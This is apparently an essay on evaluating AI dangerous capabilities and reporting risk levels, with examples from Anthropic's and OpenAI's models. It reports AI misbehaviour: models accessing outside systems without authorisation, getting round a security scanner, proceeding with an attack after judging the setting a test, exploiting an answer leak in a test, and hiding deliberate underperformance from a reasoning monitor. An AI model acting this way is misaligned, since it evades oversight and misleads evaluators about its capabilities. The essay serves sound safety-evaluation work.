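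The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short, but it now considered other unknown gaps more likely. It also revised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The revision reflected what the company had learned about how well it had been guarding the models, not a change in their abilities.

A second search can also miss incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed.

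An empty monitoring record may be only weak evidence that no attacks succeeded. If attackers succeed 20 times and the developer has a 10% chance of noticing each success, the chance that it notices none is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. If the chance of noticing each success is only 1%, the chance that it notices none rises to 82%.

Suppose the developer somehow knows that there were 1,000 independent attempts and has detected no successes. The usual 95% upper limit on p × d is then about 0.3%. If d is 50%, this limits p to about 0.6%, which is reassuring, but if d is 1%, p could be as high as 30%.

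Even a firm upper limit on p would not establish the most the model can do, because it covers only the attempts people made against the safeguards in place at the time. The same is true of red-teaming that finds nothing dangerous.

### When a model recognises a test

One advantage of monitoring over planned tests is that it shows how a model behaves outside them. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, for example by appearing more cooperative or deliberately underperforming.

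According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic considers it possible, in its August 2026 risk report, that models recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also says a model might underperform because people have instructed it to, because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it is trying to reduce monitoring.

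A model can also look more dangerous because it believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar quotes the company's account of one of its cyber incidents. Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then concluded that it was still in a simulation and went ahead. A model that takes a test for a harmless exercise might likewise attempt things it would refuse to do for a customer. The result would still be evidence of ability, but it could give a misleading impression of propensity.

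Researchers have tried to measure models' awareness of being tested from what they write while reasoning. A digest, also titled *Evaluation Awareness*, of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that the model made about 30% more comments about being in a test than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in their wording, so the extra comments may not reflect much more awareness.

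A model can also detect a test without mentioning it in its output. When Anthropic audited models in simulated scenarios, it chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model's output didn't mention being in an evaluation, but cautioned that this was far from enough to establish whether the model had detected the test.

Looking inside the model may help. Robo Rhythms' blog post *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* describes research that Anthropic published in May 2026. One copy of a model translates another's internal activations into text, and a third copy tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. If it succeeds, the text has probably captured much of what the activations contain. With this method, Anthropic found signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

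This doesn't mean that Claude performed worse on those problems. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems it doesn't recognise as tests and deliberately fails every one it does. If it recognised 26% of them, it would score 0.74 × 80%, or about 59%. That score would greatly understate its capability, but this is an extreme case, and a developer would probably notice the pattern of failures. We don't know how large the problem is in tests of dangerous capability, because a test about pathogens may be much easier to recognise than an ordinary bug, and the method may miss some cases where the model recognises a test.

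Anthropic therefore wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, and its main example is deployment monitoring. Evidence from monitoring is only partly independent of evidence from tests, though. Kumari reports that Anthropic also thinks models may understand its monitoring better than researchers believe. If so, they might behave differently where they don't expect to be monitored.

### Tests built from real use

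Developers can combine some of the realism of monitoring with the control of a planned test. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, so that models have fewer clues that they are being tested.

OpenAI builds evaluations from incidents. It paused internal use of a new long-running model after incidents such as the model getting around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. An evaluation based on such an incident can test whether another model does the same in that situation.

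A developer can get the numbers that monitoring lacks by rerunning recorded situations. If it reruns 200 of them and records every result, it knows N, and d is close to 100%, so it can estimate p directly. The estimate applies only to those situations, which all come from incidents that somebody noticed and so probably leave out the best-hidden ones. Many of them also test whether a model will break a rule rather than whether it can do something difficult, so developers should be careful about counting them as evidence of capability.

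Testers can also learn from real cases which abilities they have overlooked. Alongside its six cases of conventional weapons work, Anthropic published new evaluations of tasks such as engineering a drone to hit a moving target, and found that models were improving consistently. In biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that combining general models with specialised biological software may create capabilities that aren't apparent when testers examine each separately. The venom researcher's project was such a combination, and testers would have missed it if they had given Claude only written questions about toxins.

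## Can one reported level stand for all the evidence?

A company with quiz scores, expert opinions, trial data and misuse records still has to turn them into one level per hazard. If the results conflict, the level depends partly on how the company combines them.

### What the levels mean

OpenAI has two levels. High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while Critical capability creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

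| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a regulated or new threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real operations | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
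| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Passing an automated test doesn't settle the level, because the committee that advises OpenAI's leaders uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The framework gives no weights or formula for this judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, notes that the framework says very little about the evaluations, so readers have to look for them in system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models.

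Other companies set different thresholds. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. One of them, which concerns help for attackers with limited resources, is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has its own thresholds, and the company also publishes risk reports with an overall estimate such as "low". That estimate takes safeguards into account, whereas OpenAI's "High" describes ability before safeguards. A "low" for one company's model and a "High" for another's therefore don't show that the first model is less capable.

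### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

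OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July.

The April 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted only part of the work. That may have been consistent with the text, since failing to rule out a level isn't the same as finding that a model has reached it. But the partial halt shows that a level triggers a fixed response only if the rules also cover cases where the level is uncertain.

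By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. One piece of evidence was a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full credit if any of them lets it run its own code. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would get full credit for about 97% of the flaws (1 − 0.5⁵), so a perfect score doesn't mean every attempt works.

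OpenAI also suspected that Astra had learned about some of the flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one and used that instead. The company therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two flaws that nobody had reported.

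Human experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the machine.

This is strong evidence, because a working attack on real software is itself dangerous, whereas a quiz score only suggests danger. It doesn't quite match the threshold, though, which refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity, while the examples OpenAI describes come from a few kinds of software. The company may have unpublished evidence, but going from the published examples to "many" required a judgment. I think it was a reasonable one, since anyone who can break into a modern browser can probably break into less well-protected software too.

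### High in biology, as a precaution

OpenAI based Astra's biology level on much less direct evidence. The system card reports four sets of questions about laboratory problems, each with a pass mark based on how experts performed. The company calculates each score twice, first counting refusals as wrong answers and then counting them as right ones:

| Test | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as right | Pass mark | Result |
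|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% | Above either way |
| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% | Below either way |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, 60 questions | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% | Depends on refusals |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% | Above either way |

OpenAI uses the higher scores, counts three passes out of four and concludes that it should treat Astra as High. It describes this as a precaution that further laboratory trials might change. Elsewhere in the card, however, it says simply that Astra "reaches" the High level, so it uses "High" for both a finding and a cautious assumption.

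The third test shows why the treatment of refusals matters. Astra's scores are equivalent to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. It was right on 86% of the questions it answered (38 of 44). To reach the pass mark of 48, it needed at least 10 more right answers from the 16 questions it refused. It would probably have passed if it had answered everything, though the refused questions may have been the hardest.

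Counting refusals as right answers gives a safe upper limit, but makes a model look more capable whenever it refuses more. A model that refused all 60 questions would score 100% even if it knew no biology. OpenAI saw a mild version of this with Astra, and attributes most of the large jump in some adjusted scores to the model's safety training rather than to greater ability.

OpenAI could avoid this by running all four tests on a helpful-only model. Its own framework calls for testing a version that refuses at a negligible rate, and the company used one for most of its newer tests of Critical biology capability.

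### Significant uplift below the threshold

In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both findings can be true, because a model might save an expert team months of work without enabling it to make a weapon it couldn't have made otherwise.

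The threshold finding is still a poor summary of the uplift finding. Someone who saw only "threshold not crossed" could easily assume that experts would gain little from the model. A government that wanted to know how much faster a hostile state's laboratory could work would learn more from the uplift finding, even though only the threshold finding determines which protections the threshold requires.

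Anthropic's threshold resembles OpenAI's Critical level in biology, since both concern new weapons. Neither Mythos 5 nor Astra reached the relevant threshold, but they may not be equally capable. The companies word their thresholds differently and use different tests, and one model could be closer to its threshold than the other.

### Four ways to combine the same results

The effect of the rule is easiest to see with invented numbers. Imagine a biology model with four test results, two above their pass marks and two below:

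| Test | Result | Pass mark | Result divided by pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 60% right | 40% | 1.50 |
| Practical tasks, fine-tuned copy | 55% completed | 50% | 1.10 |
| Experts questioning a helpful-only model | Usable plans in 40% of sessions | 50% | 0.80 |
| Laboratory trial with novices | 1.3 times as many succeed | 2 times | 0.65 |

The model is High if only its highest result counts, because it did so well on the virology questions, but it is below High if all the tests must agree.

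If the reported level is based on an average, it depends on the weights. Equal weights give 4.05/4, or about 1.01, which is just enough for High. If the developer considers the trial the most realistic test and counts it twice, the average is 4.70/5, or 0.94, and the model falls below High.

Even with equal weights, the average depends on how the developer expresses each result. A success rate 1.3 times as high is a gain of 30%, and the pass mark of 2 times is a gain of 100%. Measured as a gain, the trial's result is 0.30 of its pass mark instead of 0.65. This lowers the equal-weight average to 0.93, again below High, although the volunteers' performance hasn't changed.

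The last rule leaves the decision to a committee, which assigns High unless the evidence rules it out. Suppose the trial's 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.1. The committee chooses High because the interval includes the pass mark of 2. A larger trial with the same result might have an interval from 1.1 to 1.5. If the committee trusts the trial more than the questions, it could then reasonably decide that the model is below High. Better evidence can therefore change the level even when the best estimate stays the same.

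| Rule | Level |
|---|---|
| Highest result decides | High |
| All tests must agree | Below High |
| Average with equal weights | High |
| Average that counts the trial twice | Below High |
| Committee, High unless ruled out | High |

The number of tests also affects the reported level. Suppose the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of wrongly rating a harmless model High. A developer that reports the highest result will then wrongly assign High 19% of the time with four tests and 40% of the time with ten. If the developer instead requires all the tests to agree, adding tests makes it more likely to miss a dangerous model. When each test has an 80% chance of catching one, all four will catch it only 41% of the time, and all ten only 11%. Real tests usually overlap, so the changes would be smaller, but under either rule a company could change its models' levels just by adding tests.

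The right rule depends on the evidence. One working attack on a browser proves that a model can attack it, however many other attempts fail, so it was sensible to base Astra's cyber level on the highest result. One high quiz score is much weaker evidence that a model can help someone grow a pathogen. If the tests cover separate steps and an attacker needs the model's help with all of them, the lowest result is more informative than the highest.

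Astra's actual biology results would also lead to different levels under different rules. They would be High if the highest result decided, but below High if all four tests had to agree. An equal-weight average would also give High, because Astra's virology score was so far above a low pass mark. OpenAI chose High as a precaution, but someone who knows only the level can't tell whether another rule would have given a different one.

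### Why a single level is useful

A single reported level can help a company act on a table of twenty results that it might otherwise discuss for weeks without deciding anything. When OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, it had a recognised reason to restrict work on the model, and it announced new controls the next day. The test results could have raised concern without the word "Critical", but staff would not have known from them which concern was serious enough to justify slowing down.

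A level also makes it easier to hold a company to its promises. Outsiders usually can't judge whether an R² of 0.40 on a protein test should worry them, but they can see that a company called a model Critical and ask whether it strengthened its protections as promised.

And a level suits decisions in which one mistake is far worse than the other. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous enough to need stronger protection, L the cost of failing to protect it and C the cost of protecting it unnecessarily. Protection is worth it when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the expected waste:

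p × L > (1 − p) × C

This rearranges to p > C/(C + L). If a missed danger would be 20 times as bad as unnecessary protection, the company should act once p is above 1/21, or about 5%. It can therefore be right to apply the safeguards for Critical to a model that probably isn't Critical. If the company waited until the tests agreed, it would usually act too late.

This argument supports acting on weak evidence, but not reporting the action as a measurement. "We are protecting this model as if it were High" and "we have found that this model is High" can lead to identical safeguards, but other researchers would learn different things about the model from each statement.

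### What a level leaves out

Critics of single levels object most strongly to the loss of test conditions, such as whether the testers used a helpful-only model, how many attempts they allowed and how they handled refusals. For example, OpenAI notes that its published benchmark results for Astra come not from the default product but from a configuration with Daybreak Blue access, which is for defensive cybersecurity work. Both configurations use a model with the same Critical label.

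A defender of a single reported level can reply that the level should describe only the capability that safeguards must contain, and that the developer reports the safeguards separately.

That is a good answer for a company that tests ability with the safeguards off. It's less convincing when the model still refuses some test questions, as happened with OpenAI's four biology question sets. Refusals make it harder to compare scores with earlier models' scores, because a higher score might reflect more knowledge, more caution or both. The defender can fairly reply that OpenAI published both scores, but that supports publishing more than the level.

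A low score on a dangerous-capability test can also be less reliable if the model may have underperformed on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. The monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect such underperformance if Astra attempted it.

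The experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability when told to, not that it does so on its own. A model can't fake a working browser attack, so the possibility of hidden ability doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical level in cybersecurity. In biology or AI research, however, a model could in principle hide its ability and look less capable than it is. "Critical" in one domain and "below Critical" in another are therefore not equally certain, even when the same committee assigns both.

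Critics also worry that people will compare levels between companies. The framework gives OpenAI a reason to do this, because OpenAI may relax its requirements in a domain if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. It also promises to stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions help, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards in response to a rival model that it wouldn't have rated High in its own tests.

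*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* favors keeping the Low and Medium levels, which had made it possible to place models on a scale from 0 (no danger) to 4 (a model that nobody should train further). OpenAI dropped them because they had no practical role in its decisions. The two remaining levels are enough to trigger safeguards but too few to show progress, since a model can improve a great deal without moving from High to Critical.

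But extra levels would have to correspond to real differences, and OpenAI's tests don't show that the steps on a scale from 0 to 4 would be equal.

### One number for every company

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models more easily and to inform shared safety standards.

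To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each piece of text that actually came next. For a text of T pieces, the logarithm of perplexity is:

log-perplexity = −(1/T) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T)

A better predictor gives the right continuation a higher probability, so its score is lower. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right continuation was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. According to Pachocki, capabilities he calls transformative in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at scores below 0.8. OpenAI expects more of them between about 0.68 and 0.7.

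Perplexity is attractive because it doesn't depend on a choice of hazard tests, and it might give developers warning before anyone knows which new skill to look for. Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it is a good candidate for one measure of progress.

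Perplexity could not replace levels, even for a single model. A model has one perplexity score on a given text, but Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. Developers could set a different perplexity limit for each hazard, much as two hazards can become serious at different points on one ability scale, but they would need the hazard tests to decide where to put the limits.

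Perplexity also doesn't reflect some gains in ability. The Vanguard USA reports that Pachocki himself acknowledges that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity. Better tools must have the same effect. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while giving attackers a much more useful product.

The number also would not yet make models from different developers comparable, because OpenAI's figures come from its own private code and other developers use different data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks laboratories' scores cannot be compared directly, and that Pachocki set no first limit or date. A shared test text that every developer kept out of training would help, but companies would have to agree on what it should contain, since a model that predicts computer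 code well may be worse at predicting biology papers.

### Profiles, conditions and ranges

A company can keep a level and report more of the evidence with it. One way is to publish a capability profile, which shows the main results side by side. For Astra in biology, the profile might look like this:

| Question | What the tests found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model solve laboratory problems on paper? | Above expert pass marks on two sets of questions, below on one, undecided on one | Whether it would pass the third set without refusals |
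| Can it predict how a change to a virus shell affects packaging? | 0.528, against a pass mark of 0.600 | How closely this task relates to weapons work |
| Can it predict how changes to a human protein affect its function? | 0.40, or 0.35 for a helpful-only version, against 0.60 | Where the pass mark should be |
| Can it predict which animal cells a coronavirus can enter? | 0.42, or 0.45 for a helpful-only version, against 0.75 | The same |
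| Can it predict how a virus and its bacterial host will evolve? | 13.13, or 12.58 for a helpful-only version, against 9.40 (lower is better) | The same |
| Is it better than its predecessor in outside tests? | Better at reproducing biological AI models, worse on one set of questions, about equal on another | Whether the differences would matter in practice |
| Does it help novices in a laboratory? | OpenAI cites earlier trials | Whether further trials would change the level |

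This explains why the company chose High but not Critical. The model is strong on questions about known laboratory work but did not reach the pass mark on any of the four design tests. Refusals can't explain most of the shortfall, because the helpful-only version did only slightly better in two of the three tests with scores for both versions, and worse in the third.

The pass marks are also uncertain. OpenAI says it had difficulty setting them for the three newest tests, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Another group of experts might have chosen different marks. A moderate change to the mark on the evolution test would probably still leave the result at "not Critical", because Astra was far from the mark, but the result on the virus shell was much closer.

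A company could fill a profile with low scores on tests that are easy to fail and let readers conclude that the model is harmless. Readers might also average the rows, using weights even less justified than the company's. Companies should therefore include the overall level in the profile and state which results decided it.

Another option is to attach conditions to the level. Instead of "Critical in cybersecurity", OpenAI could say that Astra, with suitable tools and no refusals, can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on well-protected software without step-by-step human guidance. It could separately report what attackers can get from the default product. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

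A useful statement of a model's dangerous capability specifies the attacker, their access to the model, how hard testers tried to elicit its best performance, and the outcome the model could help the attacker achieve. A report would need separate statements for a novice who uses the public product and an expert who has stolen the weights, even though the reported level is the same.

OpenAI already plans its safeguards somewhat like this. It checks whether the combined protections are sufficient for a model's capabilities and access at each of three stages: sealed research environments, use by employees, and use by customers. A published level with the same conditions would be closer to how the company makes decisions.

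However, too many conditions would make levels useless. A developer could define the attacker so narrowly that no real person fitted the description, and then truthfully report that the model had not crossed the threshold. Governments or industry bodies could prevent this by defining a small set of standard attackers that every company must consider.

Reporting a range of scores is the simplest improvement. For any test with refusals, the lowest possible score counts them all as wrong and the highest counts them all as right. If the whole range is on one side of the pass mark, refusals don't affect the decision. On the hands-on knowledge test, Astra's range from 63.3% to 90.0% includes the pass mark of 80%, so the result is undecided until somebody tests a model that answers all the questions. OpenAI's count of three passes out of four doesn't show this, although readers can work it out from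 the two scores beside it.

Besides a range for refusals, testers should report the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of questions. They should keep this separate from any allowance for prompts they didn't try, because one combined range would suggest more precision than they have.

### Standards and access for outsiders

How useful a profile is depends on the information behind it. Under STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard that began with chemical and biological tests, developers should explain how a test relates to a threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's performance and what human baseline they used. They should also explain how the results affected their conclusion.

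OpenAI and SecureBio both tested Astra on virology troubleshooting questions. OpenAI reports 55.8% and 63.1%, depending on how it treats refusals, while SecureBio reports 57.8% with refusals excluded. SecureBio also tested a pre-release version. Without these details, the three numbers would look like conflicting measurements of one ability, even though scoring accounts for at least part of the difference.

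A standard can't specify which rule a company should use to combine results, but it can require the company to name its rule before testing begins. That would remove the temptation to double a trial's weight after seeing that doing so brings the model below a threshold. A committee would still need some freedom to respond to surprises, such as a broken test. OpenAI retired one protein test after unfinished versions of its model had used a variable's name to work out how many correct answers each task contained. A company could allow such exceptions as long as it published the original rule and the reason for departing from it.

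Outside evaluators can check more than a published report contains, but only if the developer gives them suitable access. With black-box access, they can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds, for example, a helpful-only version of the model or a view of its reasoning. With white-box access, evaluators can also inspect or change the weights, so they can do their own fine-tuning. Information and time also matter. A team with full access for two days may find less than a team with partial access for two months.

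The phrase "external testing" can cover different levels of access. SecureBio received a helpful-only version of Astra, and the developer switched off its production filters for the capability tests. The UK AI Security Institute, which examined how easy the model was to monitor, had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent. It also didn't always receive summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80% were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The institute therefore made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall. Readers need to know what access each tester had to understand why the institute's report supports a narrower conclusion than SecureBio's.

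A helpful-only model is dangerous if someone steals it from an evaluator, and each additional team with access is another target for thieves. This risk is a good reason to limit access to a model like Astra, but it doesn't justify treating the result of a limited test as if it came from a thorough one.

The EU's AI Act already requires more than a reported level. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and document adversarial testing. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to help show that they comply. The code asks them to define risk tiers and to give regulators a report on each such model. It also calls for appropriate access for independent evaluators, though how much is appropriate depends on the model and the question.

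Regulators can therefore see evidence that the public can't. Withholding details of a new attack or a pathogen is sensible, because they could help criminals. It is harder to justify withholding the number of attempts, how testers treated refusals, or the rule that turned the results into a level. Publishing these would seldom help an attacker, and without them outsiders can't tell whether two companies mean the same thing by a level.
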